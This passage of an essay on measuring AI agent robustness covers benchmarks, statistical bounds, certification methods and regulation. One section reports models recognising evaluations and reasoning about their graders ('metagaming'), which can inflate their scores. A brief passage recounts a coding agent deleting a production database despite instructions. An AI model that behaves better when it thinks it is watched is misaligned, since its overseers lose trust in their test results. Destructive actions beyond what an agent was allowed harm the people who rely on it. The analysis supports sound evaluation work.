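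The *AgentRobustBench* results show a similar reversal. Qwen3.5-9B scored 61.3% on typos and 29.2% on runtime errors, while MUA-RL-14B scored 56.3% and 42.6%. With a mix of 90% typos and 10% runtime errors, Qwen3.5-9B leads 58.1% to 54.9%. With equal weights, MUA-RL-14B leads 49.5% to 45.2%. The difference on typos is within the margin of error, so Qwen3.5-9B's lead in the 90/10 mix is weak.

A benchmark that reports a single average gives each type of problem a weight, even if its designers didn't intend to. The overall score in *AgentRobustBench* counts every altered task equally, so the weight of each group of problems depends on how many types the designers listed in it, not on how often those problems occur. Six types of runtime error, each applied to 199 tasks, make up 34% of the total, and typos make up 6%. An airline can correct for this by weighting the separate scores by how often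 each problem appears in its own logs.

### Whether the model can tell that it is a test

A test can match real conditions closely and still be unrealistic if the model recognises it as a test. A customer called John Smith, an invented booking system or a timeout at the same point in every run might suggest to the model that it is being tested. It may then be more careful about checking the policy or asking for confirmation than it would be with a real customer.

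Let g be the share of runs in which the model recognises the test, s₁ its success rate in those runs and s₀ its success rate in the others. The measured score is

g · s₁ + (1 − g) · s₀.

Suppose a model recognises a share g of runs as tests, and succeeds at rate s₁ on those and s₀ on the rest. If recognition causes the difference, and the model would behave in real use as it does when it doesn't recognise a test, the test overstates its success rate by g(s₁ − s₀). For example, a model that recognises half of the runs and succeeds on 95% of those but 80% of the rest scores 87.5%, which is 7.5 points too high.

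OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) treats a model's recognition that it is being tested as a limit on what safety tests can show. The updated card warns that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings, and that this result has to be read alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. The card also covers "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons in writing about how someone will grade or reward it. OpenAI uses "metagaming" broadly, for any reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario's story.

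The news site Transformer reported that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated much more often than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also writes out less of its reasoning, so it may recognise tests more often than its written reasoning shows. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence" about whether the model was aligned.

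Those tests measured misbehaviour, not failures caused by typos or timeouts, so they don't show how much recognising a test changes an agent's robustness score. The effect probably depends on the task. Knowing that a timeout is artificial won't help an agent that can't find another way to get the booking. But that knowledge could easily affect whether the agent asks the customer to confirm before cancelling, because asking depends more on care than on ability.

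If the model recognizes that it is being tested, the comparison between clean and perturbed runs could also be distorted. For example, a strange error message could reveal the test and make the model more careful, so the results would understate the damage the error would do in real use. Testers can look for this by comparing how often the model mentions a test in clean and perturbed runs, although this would miss cases where the model recognizes the test but doesn't mention it in its written reasoning.

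## Should a test use typical, rare or worst-case perturbations?

An airline may know how often customers write vague messages and how often its tools fail, but which of these problems it should test depends on what it wants to claim. Testing typical problems shows how well the agent usually serves customers, and testing unusual ones can reveal rare but expensive mistakes. To claim that a fraudster couldn't exploit the agent, the airline has to search for the most damaging input a fraudster could send.

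### Average, tail and worst case

Imagine that in every 1,000 conversations the agent makes 19 mistakes that cost $5 each and one wrong refund that costs $2,000. The average cost per conversation is

(19 × 5 + 1 × 2,000) / 1,000 ≈ $2.10.

A tail measure averages only the costliest conversations. For the costliest 1%, which is ten conversations, it gives

(2,000 + 9 × 5) / 10 = $204.50.

The worst case is $2,000.

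The average is the right figure for setting a budget or judging ordinary service. A small sample is often enough to estimate an average success rate, but not an average cost that depends mostly on one rare mistake. A test of 1,000 random conversations would have a 37% chance of missing the $2,000 refund (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), in which case the estimated average cost would be about ten cents.

A tail measure gives more weight to severe mistakes, but someone has to decide how severe each kind of mistake is, and there are few examples to learn from. Glasserman, Kang and Kang face the same difficulty with financial scenarios in *Stress Scenario Selection by Empirical Likelihood*. They want to weigh each outcome's likelihood against its severity, but data on extreme outcomes are limited.

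Testers can get more data by creating the rare condition on purpose. For example, the agent might refund the wrong booking only when two bookings share a surname and a date, and then only a fifth of the time. In 100 conversations with such bookings, a tester should see about 20 wrong refunds. If such bookings come up in one conversation in 200, multiplying the two rates, as with tool faults, gives 0.2 × 1/200, or one wrong refund in 1,000 conversations. This works only if someone has already identified the condition.

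The worst case matters most when someone can choose the input to exploit the agent. A fraudster who learns how to trigger the $2,000 refund can do so in every conversation, so the trigger's rarity in ordinary use no longer limits the damage. A worst-case test also doesn't require an estimate of how often each variant occurs. But its result is weak evidence about ordinary service, including whether the agent grants the refunds it should.

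### What a test without failures shows

If an agent fails on a share p of variants, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 300, this chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

If an agent has no failures in 300 runs, each with a randomly drawn perturbation, its failure rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs, so showing that failures occur less than once in 1,000 runs takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, and showing less than once in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

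The Clopper–Pearson method extends this calculation to tests with some failures. It finds the highest failure rate that would still give a 5% chance of seeing as few failures as the test found. If the agent in the example failed on the 301st run, the bound would jump from 1.0% to about 1.6%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes such jumps as a drawback of the method. It also points out that when a test finds no harmful outputs, the lower bound on their probability is zero, which is uninformative.

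These bounds assume independent draws. Thirty rewordings of each of ten requests are not 300 independent draws from what customers ask, because an agent that can do a task may well succeed on all 30 versions of it. The bounds also apply only to the distribution the tester sampled. If the test contained no outdated policies, 300 successes don't show how the agent would handle one.

### A worst case depends on the search

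Worst-case scores have a different problem, because they get worse as testers try more variants. If an agent fails on a share q of the variants of a task, a test that tries k of them at random finds at least one failure with probability

1 − (1 − q)^k.

| Variants tried per task | Agent that fails on 1% of variants | Agent that fails on 5% of variants |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 23% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% |
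| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The better agent would fail a worst-of-50 test more often than the other agent would fail a worst-of-5 test (39% compared with 23%). Worst-case scores are therefore comparable only if the searches were equally thorough.

The search method matters as well as the number of attempts. Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025), in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, added misleading tools to an agent's list over ten rounds and counted a run as a success only if the agent chose a suitable tool every time. When the program that wrote the tools could see the agent's previous choice, the success rate was at most 20%, with 95% confidence. Without that feedback, the upper bound was 37% for the same number of queries.

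### Realistic types, damaging examples

For *AgentNoiseBench*, a team from the Chinese company Meituan and two universities studied large-scale logs of people using agents and chose types of noise that were both common and damaging. Their published examples start from an airline customer who asks how many suitcases a reservation allows.

| User noise | Example | Tool noise | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
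| Ambiguous | The customer no longer mentions the reservation | Execution failure | "Service unavailable" |
| Inconsistent | "Either one or three suitcases" | Incomplete | The cabin class is missing |
| Redundant | The customer asks the same thing twice | Redundant | Extra timestamps and system codes |
| Topic drift | The customer also asks about meals and seats | Misleading | A note that passengers can often bring extra bags |
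| Boundary probing | The customer asks about taking one bag too many | Erroneous | First class and three bags, instead of economy and one |

A language model G writes the noise. It receives an input x, which is either a customer's message or a tool result, together with a set of instructions θ. The team searched for the instructions that did the most harm to a reference agent, A_ref:

θ* = argmax L(A_ref, G(x; θ)), subject to G(x; θ) being solvable.

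L measures how much worse the reference agent, OpenAI's 2025 model o3, does. The search changed only the instructions, not the model that followed them. The team then tested every agent with the same final instructions.

They tested 24 models on a quarter of the tasks from *τ²-Bench* and from VitaBench, which includes delivery orders, and on 500 search questions. Each model attempted each task four times. Scores fell by 20.8% on average, and tool noise generally did more harm than user noise. These are some of the success rates on *τ²-Bench*:

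| Model | No added noise | Tool noise | User noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max (reasoning) | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| o3 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Qwen3-Max did best on the original tasks, but GPT-5.2 did best under tool noise. For most models, noise in the middle of a run did more harm than noise near the start or end. The team suggests this is because agents reason more cautiously early on and have fewer choices left near the end.

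The results for individual types of noise may be unreliable because the detailed tables appear to contain errors. On the airline tasks, each of the 16 listed models has exactly the same average score with boundary probing as with no noise. o3's score on unaltered delivery tasks is 39.0% in one table and 53.7% in another.

The team also proposes a stricter measure, which counts a run as a success only if every step and the final outcome were valid. This catches agents that reach the right answer by luck. But it would probably also fail an agent that believed a wrong value at first, then checked it and recovered, which is what a robust agent should do.

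### Is noise chosen for damage still realistic?

Noise can belong to a realistic type and still be unusually severe for that type. Suppose that 90% of vague messages are only slightly vague and cause failures 5% of the time, while 10% are very vague and cause failures 50% of the time. The failure rate on real vague messages is

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 9.5%.

A generator that learned to write only very vague messages would produce a failure rate of 50%, even though each message could have come from a real customer. A tester who knew how common such messages were could give them less weight, but would still need to test milder messages. *AgentNoiseBench* doesn't report how often each type appeared in the logs, so readers can't adjust the weights themselves.

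Searching for damaging variants also makes the solvability check more important, because unsolvable variants do the most damage and the search will tend to find any that the check misses. The paper requires solvable variants but doesn't explain how the team checked them. The erroneous record in the airline example contains no sign of the error, so the test is fair only if the agent can find the correct details elsewhere.

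The benchmark doesn't measure each agent's worst case either, because the team optimised the noise against only one of them. On *τ²-Bench*, o3 lost a smaller share of its score than any other model under both kinds of noise. The noise harms other models too, but optimising it against each one separately might do more damage. The paper also doesn't compare the optimised instructions with ordinary ones, so we can't tell how much harm the optimisation added.

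The scores are therefore good evidence that agents are vulnerable to kinds of problems that occur in real use, and they can be used to compare agents under the same demanding instructions. They don't predict how often GPT-5.2 would fail real customers.

### The worst plausible case

Bank regulators have faced the same conflict between realism and severity. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards, requires banks to test themselves against scenarios that are both plausible and severe. *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios* (Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues, 2009) proposes limiting how implausible a scenario may be and then searching for the worst loss within that limit.

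They measured implausibility by the Mahalanobis distance,

M(r) = √((r − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (r − μ)),

where r lists the values in a scenario, such as interest rates and economic output, and μ lists their expected values. The covariance matrix C records how much each value varies and which ones tend to move together. With only one value, M is the number of standard deviations from the mean. The test allows every scenario with M(r) ≤ k. Like a norm ball, this set surrounds a normal point, but its shape comes from data on what actually varies.

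For the airline, r could contain the error rates of the lookup and cancellation tools. If these have a correlation of 0.8, a day on which both are two standard deviations above normal has a distance of about 2.1. A day on which one is two standard deviations above normal and the other is two below has a distance of about 6.3. Each rate is equally unusual on both days, but the second combination is much less plausible.

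Breuer and colleagues applied the method to a simulated portfolio of 100 loans, worth a million euros in total, which borrowers had to repay in Swiss francs. The expected profit was 16,001 euros. A hand-picked scenario in which the economy shrank by 3% lowered it only to 15,950. The worst scenario at the same distance, 5.42, turned it into a loss of 98,101, mainly because the exchange rate changed. They conclude that hand-picked scenarios can give a false sense of safety.

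The search also found losses that arose only when several factors changed together. With a limit of k = 4, the exchange rate alone accounted for 65.3% of the worst loss and the other factors on their own for less than 1%, so about a third came from combinations. An agent might similarly cope with a vague request or a failed lookup but not with both. *AgentNoiseBench* leaves such combinations to future work.

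The method is hard to transfer to agents because it needs a good estimate of the distribution. Breuer and colleagues assume an elliptical distribution, in which scenarios at the same distance from the mean are equally likely. El Ghourabi (2012) points out that the Mahalanobis distance doesn't work for distributions that have frequent extremes and an unknown mean and variance. Customer messages and policy documents have no mean or covariance because they are text. Error rates and delays are numeric, but long outages may make their distribution too extreme for the method.

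A rougher method would be to search for the worst case among types of problem that appear in the logs at least once in, say, 1,000 conversations. But the result would depend on how finely the tester divides the types. Outdated documents that turn up once in 500 conversations would be included, but if the tester split them into four kinds that each turn up once in 2,000, all four would be excluded. Breuer and colleagues designed their distance to avoid a related problem. Under an older measure, the calculated maximum loss on the same portfolio was 1.4 times as high when a risk manager described it with 310 factors instead of 150.

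A limit based on logs also excludes problems that haven't happened yet, such as the first failure of a new tool. An airline could use its judgement to add these, but it should report them separately because it has no data on how often they occur.

### What a certificate guarantees

A search for failures can miss the most damaging variant. A certificate, like the one for handwritten digits, instead limits the damage from every variant in a stated set. Schwinn and colleagues express the relationship as

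damage found by attacks ≤ true worst case ≤ certified limit.

They note that the two outer figures are often far apart, and that the size of language models and the complexity of text make certification even harder. Existing methods cover very different sets of perturbations.

| Method | What it guarantees | Which changes it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing | The smoothed classifier gives the same label | Every change to an image within a limit on the 2-norm |
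| Certified word substitution | The classifier gives the same label | Every combination of swaps from a fixed list |
| Random masking | The majority answer stays the same | Any text in a limited number of words or memories |
| Certified authorisation | The action is still allowed | A limited number of wrong labels plus a limited numerical error |
| Sampling certificate | The success rate is above or below a bound, with stated confidence | A stated distribution, on average |

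Jeremy Cohen and colleagues introduced randomised smoothing for images in 2019. As *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, it adds random noise to the input many times and returns the label that the classifier f gives most often:

g(x) = the label c with the highest probability that f(x + ξ) = c,

where ξ is normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. If the top label has a probability p above one half, the answer can't change within a distance of σ · Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, this distance is about 0.32. As with the digits, the proof doesn't guarantee that the label is right.

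Text has no obvious equivalent of adding a little noise to every pixel, so in 2019 two groups, led by Robin Jia and Po-Sen Huang, certified classifiers against word substitutions instead. They calculated the range of values that each part of the network could take if any word changed to one of its listed alternatives. If the correct label scores highest throughout the final range, no combination of swaps can change the prediction. A 20-word sentence with five alternatives per word has 6²⁰ versions, or about 3.7 quadrillion, which is too many to test one at a time. But the certificate doesn't show that the listed swaps preserve the meaning, and it doesn't cover reordered sentences.

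Random masking hides part of the input on each run and takes a majority vote across runs. *SMSR* (2026) applies this to an agent's memory, where an attacker controls a limited number of entries. For example, if each run uses four of 20 memories chosen at random and an attacker has planted one, only 20% of runs will include it. The planted memory can change at most those 20% of votes, so it can't overturn an action that leads by more than 40 percentage points. This guarantee holds whatever the attacker writes in that memory, so it doesn't require a measure of distance between texts. The drawback is that each run uses only a fifth of the agent's memories.

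*CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026) certifies whether an action is still allowed if a tool result contains a small error. In its example, a credit check returns a risk score of 0.46, and the agent may approve a transaction if the score is at most 0.60. The true score could be up to 0.10 higher. The score could also be mislabeled and actually come from a sanctions check, which has a stricter limit of 0.52. Either error alone is harmless, since 0.56 is below 0.60 and 0.46 is below 0.52. With both errors, the score is 0.56 and the limit is 0.52, so the agent shouldn't approve the transaction.

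Delattre and colleagues' program checks every possible label together with the largest numerical error, and passes the decision to a person if any combination fails. The guarantee covers the policy itself if the program can run it directly as code, and otherwise covers only a trained approximation. It doesn't cover invented records or larger errors. The researchers set the limits using faults they introduced themselves, and didn't measure how common such faults are in real use.

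Sampling certificates bound how often an agent fails, but don't guarantee that it handles every variant. *Lumos* (2025) describes the general method. The tester specifies a distribution of prompts, draws from it independently, counts the successes and calculates a Clopper–Pearson interval. The tester might conclude, with 95% confidence, that the agent responds safely at least 99% of the time on that distribution. The agent may still fail on particular prompts, and an attacker could use one of those every time.

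Yeon and colleagues use this method to certify how badly agents choose tools. Their certificates are upper limits on success, so they can prove that an agent is weak but not that it is robust. With one round of misleading tools, the upper limit for Llama 3.1 8B was 50%, compared with 81% without them. The limit of 20% after ten rounds is harder to interpret because the agent has to choose correctly in every round. An agent with an independent 85% chance of being right in each round would get all ten right only about 20% of the time. The stated distribution also includes the program that adapts its tools to the agent's choices, so the certificate doesn't apply to a typical collection of tools.

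A sampling certificate can fail when the distribution changes. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) lets models answer only when their stated confidence is above a threshold. It chose thresholds to keep the error rate at or below 20% on ARC, a set of science questions, and then used them on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. Error rates on TruthfulQA exceeded the limit by up to about 30 percentage points, and by about 1 and 11 points for the two models that had been certified on ARC. An airline that certified its agent on last year's requests would therefore need new samples if its customers, tools or policies changed.

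## What can a robustness score claim?

Three 2026 studies differ on what harms agent performance most. Rabanser and colleagues found that most models handled tool faults well but differed in how well they handled reworded requests. In *AgentNoiseBench*, tool noise did more harm than user noise. Zhou and colleagues found that rewording reduced performance only slightly, while an error on the first tool call reduced it by about 30 percentage points. Readers need to know how much of the disagreement comes from the agents and how much from the tests before relying on any of these results.

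### Fifteen models and three kinds of change

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and the 26 airline tasks in *τ-bench* that have no known errors. A GAIA question has a short factual answer that the agent must find by searching the web, reading files or running code.

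Each agent attempted every task five times without changes. The team then tested three kinds of change separately:

- **Requests:** GPT-4o wrote five informal versions of each task.
- **Tool faults:** each tool call had a 20% chance of triggering a fault.
- **Formats:** the tools and their results looked different but contained the same information. For example, "flight_number" became "flightNumber", and 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM.

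The score for each change is

R = min(perturbed success rate / clean success rate, 1),

so an agent that loses a tenth of its successes scores 0.9. The team publishes the results on a dashboard, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The table below combines Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA with an earlier version of Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench, which covers 13 agents.

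| | GAIA: lowest | GAIA: median | τ-bench: lowest | τ-bench: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool faults | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Format changes | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Reworded requests | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.93 |

Faults and format changes did not reduce the typical agent's successes, but rewording the question cut its GAIA successes by almost a fifth. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that rewording matters less on *τ-bench* because only a few sequences of tool calls make sense there. On GAIA, a slightly different reading of the question can start the agent on a different web search, and later steps build on the mistake.

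Some agents don't fit this pattern. On *τ-bench*, GPT-5.5 scores 1.00 for both faults and rewording but 0.92 for format changes, according to Princeton University's *GPT-5.5* page. That is a fall from 79.5% to about 73%, or fewer than two of the 26 tasks, which could be due to chance. GPT-5.2 seems to have the lowest fault score on GAIA, 0.62. The agents in the GAIA table are unnamed, but this is the only entry that fits the dashboard's averages. On *τ-bench*, GPT-5.2 has a perfect score for faults, according to Princeton University's *GPT-5.2* page.

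In late November 2026 the dashboard still listed the same 15 agents, so it had no results for any model released after May. The team had also changed the GAIA test during the year. It closed three routes to the answers, including a file with the correct answer in a folder the agent could open. An agent that finds such a file doesn't need to understand the question, so it would look robust to rewording. The team also fixed a missing component that had made the agent fail every task with an Excel file. The lowest score for format changes was 0.67 on Princeton University's *Robustness on GAIA* page, which has an older table of 12 agents, and 0.91 later. Both the models and the test had changed, so the improvement may not be due to better models.

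### Why the three studies disagree

Two of the studies tested GPT-5.2, so they can be compared on the same model. *AgentNoiseBench* tested it with reasoning switched on. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* page gives an earlier result at a very high reasoning setting. Both studies used customer-service tasks from the same family of benchmarks.

| Share of clean successes that GPT-5.2 kept | Changes to the user's request | Tool faults |
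|---|---|---|
| *AgentNoiseBench*, on *τ²-Bench* | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Rabanser and colleagues, on *τ-bench* | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The first column matches, but partly by coincidence, because the user noise in *AgentNoiseBench* consists of vague, contradictory or wandering requests, not paraphrases. The results differ on tools. The model is unlikely to be the cause, and the tasks are similar, so the most likely cause is the faults themselves.

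One large difference is how many faults reach the agent. In the test by Rabanser and colleagues, automatic recovery hides most of them, so only about 19% of ten-call runs have a visible fault. Suppose an agent's success rate falls from 70% to 40% whenever it sees one, which is about the size of the loss that Zhou and colleagues report. Its score over ten-call runs is then

(0.81 × 0.70 + 0.19 × 0.40) / 0.70 ≈ 0.92.

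With five calls per run, it is 0.96. An agent badly harmed by faults could therefore still score close to the ceiling in this test.

The benchmarks also test different kinds of fault. According to a table by Chen and colleagues, *AgentNoiseBench* includes silent errors, such as wrong facts, whereas *AgentRobustBench* includes only announced ones. But silent errors can't fully explain the losses in *AgentNoiseBench*, because its most damaging tool noise was an announced failure, such as an unavailable service. The noise may do more harm because the designers optimised it to cause failures. The main text also doesn't specify how often the failures occurred or how long they lasted.

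Several features of *AgentRobustBench* make its losses larger. Every run in the runtime-error group has a fault, most of the models are small, and the scoring gives credit only for a correct retry. Its most damaging runtime error, a rejected login, isn't among the faults that Rabanser and colleagues used.

The format changes in the Princeton test were also mild. The agent could read the new parameter names in the tool's description, and a program translated them back before running the tool. A real update that renamed a parameter without changing the description would be harder for the agent to handle.

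The studies of rewording report their results in different units, which makes them seem to disagree more than they do. Zhou and colleagues report a loss of under 5 percentage points. A model that starts at 70% would therefore keep about 93% or more of its successes, which is close to the *τ-bench* median of 0.93. Only the GAIA results are clearly worse.

Faulty paraphrases might explain some of the GAIA loss. The only automatic filter that Rabanser and colleagues describe removed versions shorter than ten characters. One of their published examples asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A rewording begins "hey so the eiffel tower is in france right?" and asks about Paris, which gives the answers to two of the steps. That would make the task easier, but a version that lost a detail would make it harder or impossible. Unless people check the paraphrases,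 nobody can tell how much of the loss comes from the agents.

The studies also seem to disagree about reasoning. Rabanser and colleagues found that reasoning models were generally more reliable, while *AgentNoiseBench* concludes that they were less robust than other models in most settings. But *AgentNoiseBench* bases this conclusion on a comparison between groups that contain different models. Eight models in its results appear both with and without reasoning. With reasoning on, six of the eight kept a larger share of their successes under tool noise on *τ²-Bench*, and five did on VitaBench.

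*ToolRobustBench* (2026) also supports the finding that tools are the weak point. Across its 15,456 test cases, each with one kind of change, agents that did well on the clean tasks lost the most performance when the tools' output changed. But the pattern isn't universal even within *AgentNoiseBench*, where GPT-5.2 kept 85% of its successes on VitaBench under both tool noise and user noise.

Differences in fault rate, fault type and scoring could together explain most of the disagreement about tools, but they don't explain why announced failures harmed strong models so much in *AgentNoiseBench*. To find out, someone would have to run the same models on the same tasks with each study's faults, at the same rate and for the same length of time.

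### What a capped ratio hides

Dividing the perturbed success rate by the clean one makes it easier to compare agents of different ability, but it also removes information.

| Clean → perturbed success | Score | Change in success | Change in number of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% → 72% | 0.90 | −8 points | +40% |
| 40% → 36% | 0.90 | −4 points | +7% |
| 40% → 48% | 1.00 | +8 points | −13% |

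The first two agents have the same score, although the first loses twice as many tasks when the tasks are perturbed. An airline that pays staff to fix each failure would then need 40% more staff for the first agent but only 7% more for the second.

The score also doesn't show which agent is better under perturbation. One agent on the GAIA page scored 1.00 for reworded questions, with a clean success rate of 34.4%. Another scored 0.88 with a clean rate of 79.2%, so it answered about 70% of the reworded questions correctly, about twice as many as the first agent.

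Capping the ratio at 1 hides improvements, such as the one in the third row. An improvement could indicate a problem with the test, such as a paraphrase that gives away part of the answer, or it could mean that the original task was unclear.

The limit biases averages too. Suppose a perturbation has no effect, and chance makes the uncapped ratio vary around 1 with a standard deviation of σ. The limit removes the lucky results but keeps the unlucky ones, so if the variation is roughly normal, the average score is

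1 − σ / √(2π).

With σ = 0.1, this is 0.96, so an average of 0.96 across several agents may reflect no real loss. But ten of the 15 fault scores on GAIA round to 1.00, and in some of these cases the agent probably did better with faults than without them.

Readers can avoid these problems if the tester publishes both success rates, the difference between them and its confidence interval. The interval is often wide. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 75%, a test needs about

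(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090

independent runs in each condition. Using the same tasks in both conditions reduces this number, but 26 tasks with five runs each give only 130 runs, and repeated runs of one task are not independent.

### Comparing a changed run with an unchanged one

Some studies instead count how often a perturbation changes the outcome. This measure needs a baseline, because outcomes also vary between unchanged runs. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p, two independent runs disagree with probability

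2p(1 − p).

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability 0.7, two independent runs will have different outcomes with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. A tester who ran the task once, reworded it and ran it again would therefore see a different outcome 42% of the time even if the wording made no difference.

A real effect adds surprisingly little to this figure. If rewording lowers the success rate from 70% to 60%, the runs disagree with probability

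0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46.

A ten-point loss raised the inconsistency by only four points. The tester should therefore compare the original run with repeated runs of the same version, as well as with runs of the changed version.

The baseline has to come from individual tasks, not from the overall success rate. An agent with a 70% success rate might succeed every time on 70% of the tasks and never on the rest. Then two runs without perturbations would always agree on each task.

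The consistency score on the Princeton dashboard contains the necessary information. For each task it is

C = (2p̂ − 1)²,

where p̂ is the share of runs that succeeded. It equals 1 if every run has the same outcome and 0 if half succeed and half fail. If C is the average over all tasks and each task has K runs, two of those runs disagree on average with frequency

D = (1 − C)/2 × K/(K − 1).

The agents' consistency scores on GAIA range from 0.58 to 0.84. With five runs per task, a score of 0.58 means that two unchanged runs of the same agent would disagree on about 26% of tasks, and a score of 0.84 means they would disagree on about 10%. The runs varied this much even though the team had switched off random sampling wherever the model allowed it.

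The dashboard's original formula gave a consistency score of 0 to every task whose runs didn't all have the same outcome. An agent that succeeded on four runs out of five got the same score as one with an almost even split. The corrected formula gives the agent with four successes 0.36. Readers who compare scores from before and after the correction could mistake the effect of the new formula for an improvement in the models.

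An agent can also score high on consistency while failing most tasks. The weakest agent on GAIA, with a success rate of 12.9%, ties for the highest consistency score because it fails the same tasks every time. Gupta's measure counts a task only if all k runs succeed, so an agent gets no credit for failing consistently.

### Turning a score into a claim

If the airline tests its agent only on reworded requests, the results can't support the claim that "the agent is robust to realistic noise", because realistic noise could also include outdated policies, slow servers and false booking records. The claim also leaves out how much noise the agent can handle and how much its performance may drop.

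With invented figures, a claim that the test could support might read as follows:

> On 200 cancellation tasks, the agent succeeded in 81% of runs with the original customer messages and 78% with reworded ones, a difference of 3 points (95% confidence interval 0 to 6). The agent ran five times on each version, and a run succeeded if the booking database ended in the right state. The rewordings had the same kinds and rates of typing errors and abbreviations as the airline's messages from the previous three months. Two people checked that each rewording kept the same booking, requested action, refund destination and any conditions. The test did not cover tool faults, outdated policies or attacks.

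The claim is long, but leaving out any part would make the result harder to interpret. The table compares it with the rewording test by Rabanser and colleagues.

| Part of the claim | The airline's test | Rabanser and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | Customer's message | User's request |
| Perturbation set | Typing errors and abbreviations found in logs | Five informal versions by GPT-4o |
| Source of realism | Three months of real messages | Instructions to imitate how people type |
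| Rate | As in the logs | Every request in the perturbed condition |
| Validity check | Two people check four details | Automatic removal of very short versions |
| Oracle | Final state of the database | Final database, or exact answer on GAIA |
| Statistic | Difference in average success, with an interval | Capped ratio of average success rates |

In the second test, most of the 15 models succeeded less often when GPT-4o rewrote their tasks in an informal style, especially on GAIA. This result is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't show how much an airline agent's success rate would drop because of the way the airline's customers type.

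The claim should also identify the model version and the program that runs the model. Rabanser and colleagues used one program per benchmark and warn that other programs could give different results. If the airline later adds automatic retries to its program, the old score for tool faults no longer applies to its agent.

A list of the perturbation types in a test is not enough, because it doesn't show how often a fault occurred or whether it lasted. Xu et al. and Chen et al. both publish tables that mark only which types earlier benchmarks cover. Such tables can also contain mistakes. The table in Chen et al. lists no stale data for Gupta's *ReliabilityBench*, although the benchmark includes it at one of its fault levels.

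The oracle needs particular care when a language model is the judge. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) provides a tool that tests whether a judge's score stays the same after an edit that preserves meaning and changes after one that doesn't. In preliminary experiments with four judges and four benchmarks, no judge was reliable in every setting, and changes in formatting, wording or length could cause errors. If a perturbation makes an agent write longer replies, a judge might lower its score even though the agent did the same thing, a problem that checking the database avoids.

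Scores for separate problems also don't support a claim about those problems combined. An agent might keep 97% of its successes with reworded requests and 92% with tool faults. If the effects are independent, it would keep about 89% with both. *ToolRobustBench* tested representative combinations and found that the weaker of the two separate results wasn't enough to predict the combined one.

An average also can't rule out a rare disaster. Rabanser and colleagues discuss a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions not to. They argue that systematic evaluation could have identified the weakness before release, partly by testing whether the agent still obeyed the prohibition when the instructions were reworded. Such a test could well have helped, but only if it included a situation that could lead the agent to delete the database. If the agent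 did so once in 1,000 runs, its average success rate would fall by 0.1 percentage points. Rabanser and colleagues recognise this general problem and keep their safety scores out of the overall reliability score.

Whether a score is good enough depends on who checks the agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent with a 90% success rate may be useful to people who review its output, even if its failures are unpredictable. The same agent may be unacceptable if it issues refunds without review.

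### What law and official guidance require

The European Union's AI Act makes robustness a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems. Under Article 15, they must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, particularly those arising from interaction with people or other systems. The article mentions backup plans as one possible safeguard. A separate paragraph covers attacks, including inputs designed to make a model fail.

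High-risk systems include safety components of certain products and systems used to select job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An airline's agent would probably qualify if it screened applicants for cabin crew, but probably not if it only handled cancellations. The Act, as adopted in 2024, applied these requirements to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, so companies need to check the current date for their type of system.

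Under Article 15 of the EU AI Act, the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but the article doesn't list any perturbations, fault rates or passing scores. The Act leaves much of the technical detail to European standards. A company therefore can't show that it complies by citing a robustness score alone. It also has to explain why the faults it tested are the ones its system is likely to encounter.

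NIST, the US standards agency, offers voluntary guidance that is similarly general. Its 2023 framework for managing AI risk describes robustness as maintaining performance under a variety of circumstances, but doesn't specify which ones. Princeton University researchers commenting on a later NIST draft about benchmarks note that its practices also apply to properties such as robustness. They offer their own measures for applying the practices to these properties, because benchmarks still focus almost entirely on accuracy.

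Older safety standards are more specific about test conditions. Rabanser and colleagues cite the aviation standard DO-160, which sets tests for equipment under extreme temperatures, vibration, lightning and electromagnetic interference. Classical reliability engineering defines reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated operating conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition doesn't yet transfer to language agents, because nobody has agreed on what counts as a failure, which tasks an agent will face or which conditions it must withstand.

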